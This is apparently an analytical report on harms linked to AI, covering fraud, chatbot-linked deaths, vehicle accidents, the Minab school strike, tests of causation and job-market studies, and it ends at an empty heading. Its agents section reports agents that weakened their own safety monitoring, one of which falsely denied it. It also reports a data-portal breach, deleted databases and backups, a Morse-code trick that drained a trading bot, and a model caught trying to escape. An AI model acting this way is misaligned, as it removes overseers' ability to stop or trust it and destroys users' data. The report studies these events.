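Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%, of the nearly $21 billion in internet crime losses that the FBI recorded for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Total losses were 26% higher than in 2024.

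The FBI's 2025 report was the first to separate out complaints involving AI. The $893 million in losses came from 22,364 of these, out of roughly a million complaints in all, so AI-linked cases made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in an AI-linked case was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. By comparison, romance scams of all kinds cost $929 million, according to a brochure from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre.

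Investment scams account for 71% of all AI-linked losses, which may explain why the average is so high. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-linked losses at $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to such scams.

The 4% share could be wrong in either direction. The FBI thinks it may be too low. A mother who sends money after a call in her daughter's voice may never learn that software produced the voice, so she wouldn't mention AI in her complaint. Many fraud victims never complain at all. But a complaint may also mention AI only because the fraudster promised profits from an "AI trading system" that didn't exist, even if the fraudster never used AI. Where criminals did use AI, they might have taken some of the money without it.

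Individual cases are devastating for the victims but small next to the thresholds. The AI Incident Database includes the cases of a father in Somerset who lost £140,000 after seeing a faked video of the financial adviser Martin Lewis, and an older person in Ontario who lost nearly $1 million to a scam featuring a fake Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. In one of the best-known company cases, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million, a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold, after a video call with deepfaked colleagues in early 2024.

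Organised scam networks come closer to the threshold. One entry concerns a purportedly AI-powered platform whose users included scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. But the networks took this money from many victims, so whether it counts as one event depends on how the threshold is worded. According to MIT, malicious people cause the largest group of incidents, and the vast majority of these involve fraud and manipulation. Fraud is therefore the best example of cumulative harm, but it is unlikely to cause a single disaster because a fraudster has to persuade people one at a time.

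### Chatbots linked to suicide or violence

The evidence about chatbots consists mainly of individual tragedies, many known through lawsuits. Atherton grouped 11 of the entries from May to July under chatbots and personal harm, a category that includes deaths, dangerous advice and the exposure of children to sexual content. Nine of the entries in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) are of this kind.

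A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before his death in November 2025. Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced the delusions of a Florida man who later killed himself. A California teenager died of an overdose after reportedly asking ChatGPT about drug use many times. Other cases involve violence against others. ChatGPT allegedly helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. After a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, the allegation was that OpenAI's systems had flagged violent chats but the company hadn't alerted the police.

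There is no reliable total for deaths linked to chatbots. A death may never appear in a database unless relatives find the chats and then sue or talk to a journalist. A total could also include deaths that chatbots did not cause, because very many people in distress use them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, so a chat log from someone's last weeks is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

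Cumulative harm from chatbots could be largest, and hardest to see, in suicides. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. Among a billion AI users, that would be about 90,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the number by a tenth of one percent, 90 more people would die each year, well over the threshold of 50, and the increase would not be visible in national statistics. Chatbots might equally prevent that many deaths by encouraging people to seek help. Neither effect has been large enough for case reports to settle which is greater, and more case reports won't settle it.

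### Vehicles and robots

Physical accidents are easier to identify because there is usually a vehicle at the scene. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 18 were about machines and automated systems in the physical world. Most of these incidents caused little damage. Two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within three days, a humanoid robot kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang, and floodwater swept away a Waymo robotaxi that had driven onto a flooded road in San Antonio.

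Some incidents involved physical harm. A robotaxi struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and the city then suspended the service. Seven people were hurt when a bus in Washington State hit a low bridge after its navigation system reportedly sent it there. Two patients had strokes after sinus surgery in which an AI navigation system allegedly gave the surgeon faulty guidance.

Driver assistance has a longer record than robotaxis. The American road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part. Those deaths came one or two at a time over several years, so they count towards cumulative harm. Assessing the net effect also requires accounting for the crashes that such systems prevent, which incident databases don't record.

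A car holds only a few people, but one fault can affect a whole fleet. This happened on a small scale in Wuhan, when a system failure stopped Baidu's robotaxis in traffic and stranded some passengers. A fault that made hundreds of vehicles accelerate instead of stopping could kill far more people than any single crash, though this has not happened.

When an earthquake struck southern Turkey in February 2023, Google's alert system for Android phones underestimated its strength and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, making it one of the deadliest events in the database. AI clearly isn't responsible for the whole death toll, since the software didn't cause the earthquake. It may be responsible for some of the deaths, but nobody knows how many people would have got out of their buildings with a few seconds' more notice.

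### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents can delete files, spend money and log in to other systems, so their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads the output. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. That count depends on how much OpenAI chose to disclose as well as on how its agents behaved, and a competitor with no published cases may have had some it didn't disclose.

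The most politically serious of these incidents was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The breach did little measurable damage, and the three-month delay caused much of the alarm.

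In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). No harm to anyone was reported, so these two cases are hazards. They are more worrying than many incidents, because monitoring would let people stop an agent in a worse case.

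The damage done by other companies' agents has been more ordinary. Atherton lists a Claude Code agent that reportedly deleted an online course provider's production database along with its backups, and a Google tool that erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache. Another agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was reportedly involved in a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers in mainland China use to track their cloud spending.

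Where losses have been given a dollar figure, they are small. In May 2026 a user of the social network X reportedly tricked a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok into transferring $200,000 in tokens by sending a message in Morse code. A $1 billion loss would be 5,000 times as large. The figures are low partly because of what people have let agents control so far. An agent with access to a payment network or a power company's systems could make the same kind of mistake and do much more damage.

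### How far each kind is from a disaster

Past disasters help to show what the thresholds mean in practice. None of those in the table is known to have depended on AI.

| Event | What happened | Cost or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Ransomware disrupted a British retailer | More than £300 million (about $400 million) |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | A cyberattack stopped car production for weeks | About £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) |
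| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | A faulty security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers | About $5.4 billion for large American companies |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Malware spread far beyond Ukraine | More than $10 billion |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Flight software reacted to faulty sensor readings | 346 deaths in two crashes |

The Marks and Spencer estimate comes from the law firm Slaughter and May. The Jaguar Land Rover estimate comes from Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre and covers the company, its suppliers and its dealers. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurer Parametrix and leaves out Microsoft and all smaller firms.

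Cyberattacks are the kind of AI harm closest to causing **$1 billion** in losses in a single event. Criminals have already caused losses that large with no known need for AI, and many of them are now adopting AI tools. An AI-assisted attack could do the same if it hit a target like Jaguar Land Rover, where a stoppage also halts hundreds of other firms. Counting it as AI harm would also require good evidence that AI did a substantial part of the work. Total losses from AI-linked fraud have probably passed $1 billion already.

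The CrowdStrike outage shows that software can cause large-scale harm without an attacker. The company withdrew its faulty update in under an hour and a half, but by then millions of machines had crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. Companies increasingly let AI agents write and install software. The agent failures on record have been tiny, but an agent that released a similar update without adequate checks could cost billions.

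Nothing in the record is close to **$100 billion**. A cyberattack would have to do ten times as much damage as NotPetya, or an outage about 18 times as much as CrowdStrike's. Cyberattacks and faulty updates are again the nearest kinds, because both can spread through software that much of the world uses. AI-linked fraud would take more than a century to reach $100 billion at the 2025 rate, or about 15 years if it grew by 26% annually.

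Of the five kinds of harm, chatbot-linked violence has come nearest to **50 deaths** in a single event, though the chatbot's part in such attacks is hard to establish. The school shooting in British Columbia killed fewer than ten people. The American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 might already exceed the threshold, depending on what part an AI targeting system played. Automated vehicles kill a few people at a time, but the 737 MAX crashes show that many more can die when automated controls fail in an airliner.

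Cyberattacks are much further from causing 50 deaths than from causing $1 billion in damage. In 2024, ransomware crippled blood testing at several London hospitals, delaying thousands of appointments and operations. One hospital trust later concluded that the delay had contributed to one patient's death. Hospitals keep people alive during such attacks by switching to paper records, postponing what they can and sending emergency patients elsewhere, although these measures are expensive.

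On this record, the first large harm event is more likely to cost over $1 billion than to kill 50 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's question counts only events that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. It would exclude an AI-run attack that closed a carmaker for two months, cost $3 billion and killed nobody, even though that would be the largest AI harm event yet.

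## When a harm counts as caused by AI

Anyone can check whether a disaster passes a threshold once the deaths and damage are known. Agreeing that AI caused it is often much harder, because nearly every such harm also involves a person who chose to use the AI and an organisation that failed to check the result. The American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 killed about three times the threshold of 50 people, but people still disagree about whether it was an AI disaster.

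### Four tests of cause

Someone who says that AI caused a harm may mean any of four things:

- the harm would not have happened without AI, which lawyers call the but-for test;
- AI was the primary cause, so it did more than anything else to bring the harm about;
- AI contributed, by making the harm more likely or larger;
- an authority blames AI.

The table applies these tests to two invented cases.

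| Test | A gang uses an AI tool to shut down a carmaker | A dosing program miscalculates and 60 patients die |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Only if the gang could not have got in otherwise | Yes, unless staff would have made the same mistake |
| Primary cause | Probably not, since the gang chose to attack | Probably, unless staff ignored obvious warnings |
| Contribution | Yes, if the tool made the attack easier or faster | Yes, unless staff would have been as likely to make the mistake |
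| Blame | The police would probably blame the gang | An inquiry might blame the program, its supplier or the hospital |

The but-for and contribution tests give different answers when AI adds to an existing risk. Suppose 100 cyberattacks would succeed each year without AI, and AI raises the number to 150. AI is responsible for 50 extra attacks, but the chance that any particular attack depended on AI is one in three. In general, if AI raises the chance of a harm from *q* to *p*, and never prevents one that would otherwise have happened, the chance that a given harm depended on AI is (*p* − *q*) / *p*. This exceeds one half only if AI more than doubles the risk. Without direct evidence such as computer logs, investigators might therefore be unable to say that any single attack probably depended on AI.

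Forecasting questions use different tests. Nicholas Carlini's wording requires AI to be the "primary cause" of a harm. One prediction market excludes harms in which a person merely used AI as a tool, and another depends on whether AI is "blamed". California's SB 53 is closest to the contribution test, because its standard is whether a model would "contribute materially" to deaths or damage.

These choices matter most for cyberattacks. Humans still choose the targets in the attacks the FBI described in December, so a question that excludes AI used as a tool could exclude even a very expensive attack of this kind. A question about blame could count harms that AI didn't cause. If officials blamed a blackout on AI, the question might resolve as "yes" before engineers found that the cause was an ordinary equipment fault.

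### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during classes. The city's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). An earlier Iranian count was at least 175.

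The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as a military target. Satellite images showed three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

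An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

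The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the data company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single picture (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Officers can use it to identify a target, choose a weapon and find the unit best placed to strike. Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024.

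Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets and rank them by importance. Nobody has published evidence of what Claude did, if anything, with this building. Dario Amodei said in June that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought a human had made the final decision. The Next Web points out that he can't be sure a human made the decision if Anthropic doesn't know exactly how its models were used.

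### Human error, or software that hid it

The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible, and suspected a common human error. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The naval compound had probably been on a target list Americans had compiled over decades. People would have reviewed the targets again in the last day or two before the strike.

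On this account, AI might have prevented the disaster. The military mostly uses it to find unknown or moving targets, but this compound was fixed and already known. A computer comparison of old and new satellite images, or an ordinary internet search, might have revealed the school.

Critics of the military's use of AI focus more on speed. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that officers have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. He adds that a design flaw can have outsized effects because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. A program that merges many sources into one display could also make an old record look as reliable as a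 new one.

The strike rate alone doesn't prove that checks were hasty. If 50 people had shared the work around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The military has not published how many people checked the list, or for how long.

The two readings are compatible, because the old database explains how the school became a target, while haste or misplaced trust in the software might explain why nobody removed it from the target list. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors. But they also happen without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

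Klare calls AI's part in the strike unclear, but also writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. If true, this would strengthen the case against the software. However, neither The New York Times nor Albergotti reported it, and it conflicts with Albergotti's account of a list that humans had built over decades.

### What investigators have found

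The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the full military investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Five months later, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Pentagon advisers wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

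The October account deserves more weight than the officials' comments in March because it describes a nearly complete investigation rather than one less than two weeks old. But it is second-hand, and "overreliance" could mean several things. Officers might have trusted a recommendation from Maven, skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it, or used AI to plan so many strikes that human reviewers couldn't keep up.

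On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking the school recklessly (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). It concluded that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it properly. This complicates the explanation based on an old target list, because a tip about a commander might have prompted the strike or raised its priority. Both accounts could be true if the tip concerned a building already on the list.

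The State Department dismissed the UN report as not credible. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) argued that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

### Minab under each test

On the public evidence, the strike probably fails the **but-for test**, because planners without AI could easily have chosen the same building. The Revolutionary Guards' navy was a top American target, and the database labelled the school as part of its base. It is less certain that the same people would have died, because if the campaign had moved more slowly, the missiles might have arrived days later, when parents would probably have kept their children at home. The answer also depends on which system we imagine removing. Without Claude, Maven could still have combined the data and displayed the targets, but without Maven the first day might have gone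 differently.

AI more clearly fails the **primary-cause test**, because the wrong label and the failure to check it seem to have mattered more than any software. Carlini's wording would therefore exclude Minab, unless the Pentagon's report shows otherwise.

The strike may well pass the **contribution test**. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a mislabelled civilian building. The table shows the chance of hitting at least one such building on the first day.

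| Targets struck | Share wrongly labelled | Chance of at least one such strike |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 39% |

In the last row, AI halves the error rate, but the chance of a disaster is twice as high as in the first row because there are five times as many strikes. So AI could make each strike safer and still make a disaster more likely. These figures are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the military would have struck without Maven. If the investigators did find that overreliance on AI helped cause the strike, that would be much stronger evidence that AI contributed.

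Under the **blame test**, the result depends on whose opinion counts. The officials quoted in March blamed people, and the UN mission blamed the United States for acting recklessly. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether officers had used AI to identify the school, but that question doesn't amount to blaming AI. The strike might count if a market's rules accepted press reports of the October findings, but it could not if they required a published official finding.

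With a threshold of 50 deaths and the contribution test, there is a reasonable case that the first large AI harm event happened at Minab on 28 February 2026. Under the but-for or primary-cause test, Minab probably does not count. To be consistent, anyone who counts Minab because AI contributed should also count job losses to which AI was only one contributor.

### A listing is not a verdict

The OECD's incident monitor already lists the strike as *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*. The AI-written summary attributes the "fatal targeting error" to a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", and gives a death toll of 165 to 180. The summary goes well beyond what anyone has established.

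The label conflicts with the summary, as in the monitor's entry on Mythos. The severity label is "AI hazard", and according to the AI-written explanation, no harm has occurred. That explanation is about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, which the monitor had grouped with reports of the strike. A researcher who counted incidents by label would therefore miss the deaths.

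The OECD warns on the page against reporting this information as its official view. An entry shows that news coverage linked AI to an event, but it doesn't mean that the OECD or anyone else has investigated and reached a conclusion.

### Who could recognise an AI disaster

A court decides whether someone broke the law or owes compensation, and it may not have to rank the causes to do so. Cases can also settle without any finding, as many of the chatbot lawsuits may. An American court is unlikely to rule on Minab, because federal law bars most compensation claims over combat and over injuries abroad.

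An **accident inquiry** addresses the causal question more directly. After Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to reach its conclusions. The software had never correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, but the board named the "probable cause" as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. A forecasting question that followed the board's probable cause would not count this death as mainly caused by AI.

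Insurers have to decide what caused a loss when a policy covers some causes and excludes others. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack, but its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI, so they have a financial reason to argue that AI caused a loss, and their customers have a reason to deny it.

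A **government** can announce a cause within days, but it may have a stake in the answer. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. The Pentagon is investigating its own attack and controls when the results are released. AI laws offer little help because the EU AI Act excludes military systems and California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

An institution can also recognise a harm without recognising AI's part in it. The UN mission found that American forces had failed to verify a target. It did not have to decide what Maven contributed, because people were responsible for checking the target whether the mistake began in a database or in a model.

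### Why a disaster may not work as a warning

AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or frightening event that makes people take a larger danger seriously. Some expect an early disaster to bring agreement about the risks of AI, while others think people will explain it away.

In the influential 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained why he expected no equivalent of a fire alarm before the arrival of AI with general human abilities. A fire alarm is useful partly because everyone hears it, so people can leave a building without fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky cited an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with one in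 ten of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Disasters are more visible than technical progress, but people may still wait to see whether others treat one as a warning about AI.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, who also works on AI risk, doubted that governments would coordinate on AI after a shock smaller than Covid, because even millions of deaths had not led them to agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The United States restricted federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. Soares's comparison is weakened by the fact that scientists and governments never agreed on whether research had caused the pandemic, but the causes of many AI harms are also disputed.

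Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that a company might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. Others at the company could say that the model had imitated science fiction, or that the test had encouraged the behaviour. A real disaster would be harder to dismiss than a test finding, but people could still blame the user, staff training or an old database.

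Some shocks change behaviour quickly. Albergotti notes that single accidents led to the end of Uber's self-driving programme and of the San Francisco robotaxi service run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Both companies had a recognisable vehicle on a public street, and regulators could stop the service. Restrictions can therefore come before people agree on the cause. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied what he called "focusing events", argued that a disaster's effect on policy depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to campaign for a response.

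After Minab, people still disagree about the basic direction that military use of AI should take. Critics of military AI want more time for human checks, while some targeting experts want more AI, such as software that would compare targets with Google Maps and flag anything suspicious for human review. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon announced a new programme for AI agents after the problems with the target database became public.

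The first disaster that most institutions attribute to AI may not be the first or the largest that AI causes. Institutions would agree most easily about a failure in a civilian system that was acting without an operator, if there were complete logs and an independent investigator. A faulty update that made hundreds of robotaxis accelerate would fit that description much better than a cyberattack by a criminal gang using AI, even if the cyberattack came earlier and cost more.

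## What has happened to jobs so far

Nobody can investigate a job that an employer never advertised the way they can investigate a car crash, so economists look for AI's effect on work in statistics. They compare workers AI should affect a lot with workers it should hardly affect. They have found signs of an effect among young people in office jobs, but very little in the national totals.

In November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0% and the labour force participation rate was 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the rates were 3.6% and a little over 62%. Unemployment has risen by less than half a percentage point in four years.

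The 4.0% unemployment rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. Total employment fell by 6,000 in November, but unemployment still went down because people left the labour force, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. If all of those million people had stayed and looked for work without finding it, the rate would be about 4.6%. Low immigration also means the economy needs fewer new jobs than it used to. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

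### How economists try to isolate AI's effect

Most studies start from an AI exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or how much of it people already use AI for. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced one of the most widely used scores by rating the tasks that the US Labor Department lists for each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would also need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could halve the time for four of them alone and for two more with extra software, its score is (4 + 1) / 10, or 0.5.

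Other scores measure actual use. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how many requests to Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also separates requests in which a person hands over a whole task from those in which the person works with the model. This distinction matters because a high score doesn't mean a job is about to disappear. AI might replace an accountant, or let the accountant take on more clients.

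Researchers then compare how employment changed in more exposed jobs with how it changed in less exposed ones, a method called **difference-in-differences**. The table shows two groups of 1,000 young workers over time, one in more exposed jobs and one in less exposed jobs.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 1,000 | 890 | −110 |
| Less exposed jobs | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
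| Difference | 0 | −210 | −210 |

The exposed group's fall from 1,000 workers to 890 is a poor estimate of AI's effect on its own, because the whole economy changed over those years. The less exposed group grew by 10%, which suggests what would have happened without AI. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate, it would have 1,100 workers, so the actual 890 is 19% lower than expected.

That conclusion holds only if the two groups would have grown equally without AI. If high interest rates would have held growth in the exposed jobs to 2% anyway, the right comparison would be with 1,020 workers, and the shortfall due to AI would be 13%. Economists can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they check whether the two groups grew at similar rates before AI arrived.

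The method also misses any effect that reaches both groups. If office workers lost their jobs and stopped eating out, restaurants would cut staff too, and the gap between the groups would narrow even as total job losses grew. Difference-in-differences is therefore better at finding an early effect on one kind of worker than at measuring a spiral like the one Citrini Research described.

### A 19% gap among the young

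The table shows real figures, scaled to 1,000 workers, from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records from ADP. ADP handles pay for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The study's main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the study found no general displacement. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations, while it rose by 10% in the rest. This gap of 19% was up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

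Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before. The decline was steepest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge that comes from practice. This would explain the age pattern, though their evidence is only suggestive.

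The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points among young workers in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the discrepancy. The ADP sample also contains few firms with under ten employees, so it could miss young people who went to work for start-ups. The national comparison stops in 2024, before most of the recent improvement in AI.

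Even if the ADP figures held nationwide, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs. A 21-point shortfall among those exposed young workers is at most 1.2% of all employment, and less if any of them found other work.

The three economists call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study. Many news reports of the 19% figure leave that out.

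### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If employers had stopped hiring young office workers, we might expect many recent graduates to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Their sample was people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying.

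They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They expected 2026 to be the first summer in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment in the group did not jump compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates, who have similar qualifications but are already established, or among young people without degrees, who face the same entry-level job market but mostly do different work.

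The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't searched in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate for graduates was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in summer 2026. This makes it less likely that the official rate missed a large rise because graduates had stopped looking for work.

The study could still have missed a small rise in unemployment. If a survey reaches 3,000 graduates each summer and about 8% are unemployed, the change between two summers has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The study is good evidence against the spike in graduate unemployment that some executives had predicted. It is much weaker evidence on whether graduates found work they had trained for, since a graduate with a job in a café counts as employed.

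### Longer searches, not more dismissals

Unemployment can rise because more people lose jobs or because unemployed people take longer to find new ones. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1.5% and *f* at 30%, the rate is 4.8%. If *f* drops to 25%, the average search lengthens from three and a third months to four, and the unemployment rate rises to 5.7% even though the share of workers losing jobs stays the same.

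*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing or leaving jobs at a faster pace.

In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed also found a link between AI exposure and slower job finding. The chance of finding work fell most for people with stable employment histories, and more in highly exposed occupations than elsewhere. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one,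 which seems fair even without knowing how much of the decline among exposed workers was due to AI.

The Dallas Fed reached a different conclusion about young workers in January 2026. It attributed their lower employment in exposed jobs mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, rather than to layoffs or slow job finding among the unemployed. A student who starts work the week after graduating, for example, makes this move without being counted as unemployed. The two accounts differ on which young people are not being hired, but weak hiring is the cause in both. By September the bank had become more definite about what was behind it. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, reported evidence that AI had reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

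### Evidence from other countries

France has had a similar slowdown in hiring. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, the Banque de France, used administrative records of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model scored each occupation by how well AI could do its tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed to AI.

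Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI after November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

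Fewer people joined, but fewer also left, so the effect on the number employed could be small. Suppose an exposed occupation used to hire 100 young people a year while 95 left. After falls of 28% and 23%, it would hire 72 while 73 left, so its headcount would shrink by one a year instead of growing by five. It is also unclear which change came first. Employers may have cut hiring because of AI, or they may have had fewer vacancies because nervous employees stayed in their jobs. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

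The Banque de France (2026) reported in May that, in a separate euro-area survey, manufacturing and services firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because a firm that is already expanding has more money to spend on AI.

Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But in Britain, researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, similar to those in the United States, according to SIEPR.

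Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a 2025 study in which Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. AI adoption had no effect on either. Because the study surveyed workers, it can't show what happened to people who weren't hired.

### Why sound studies can disagree

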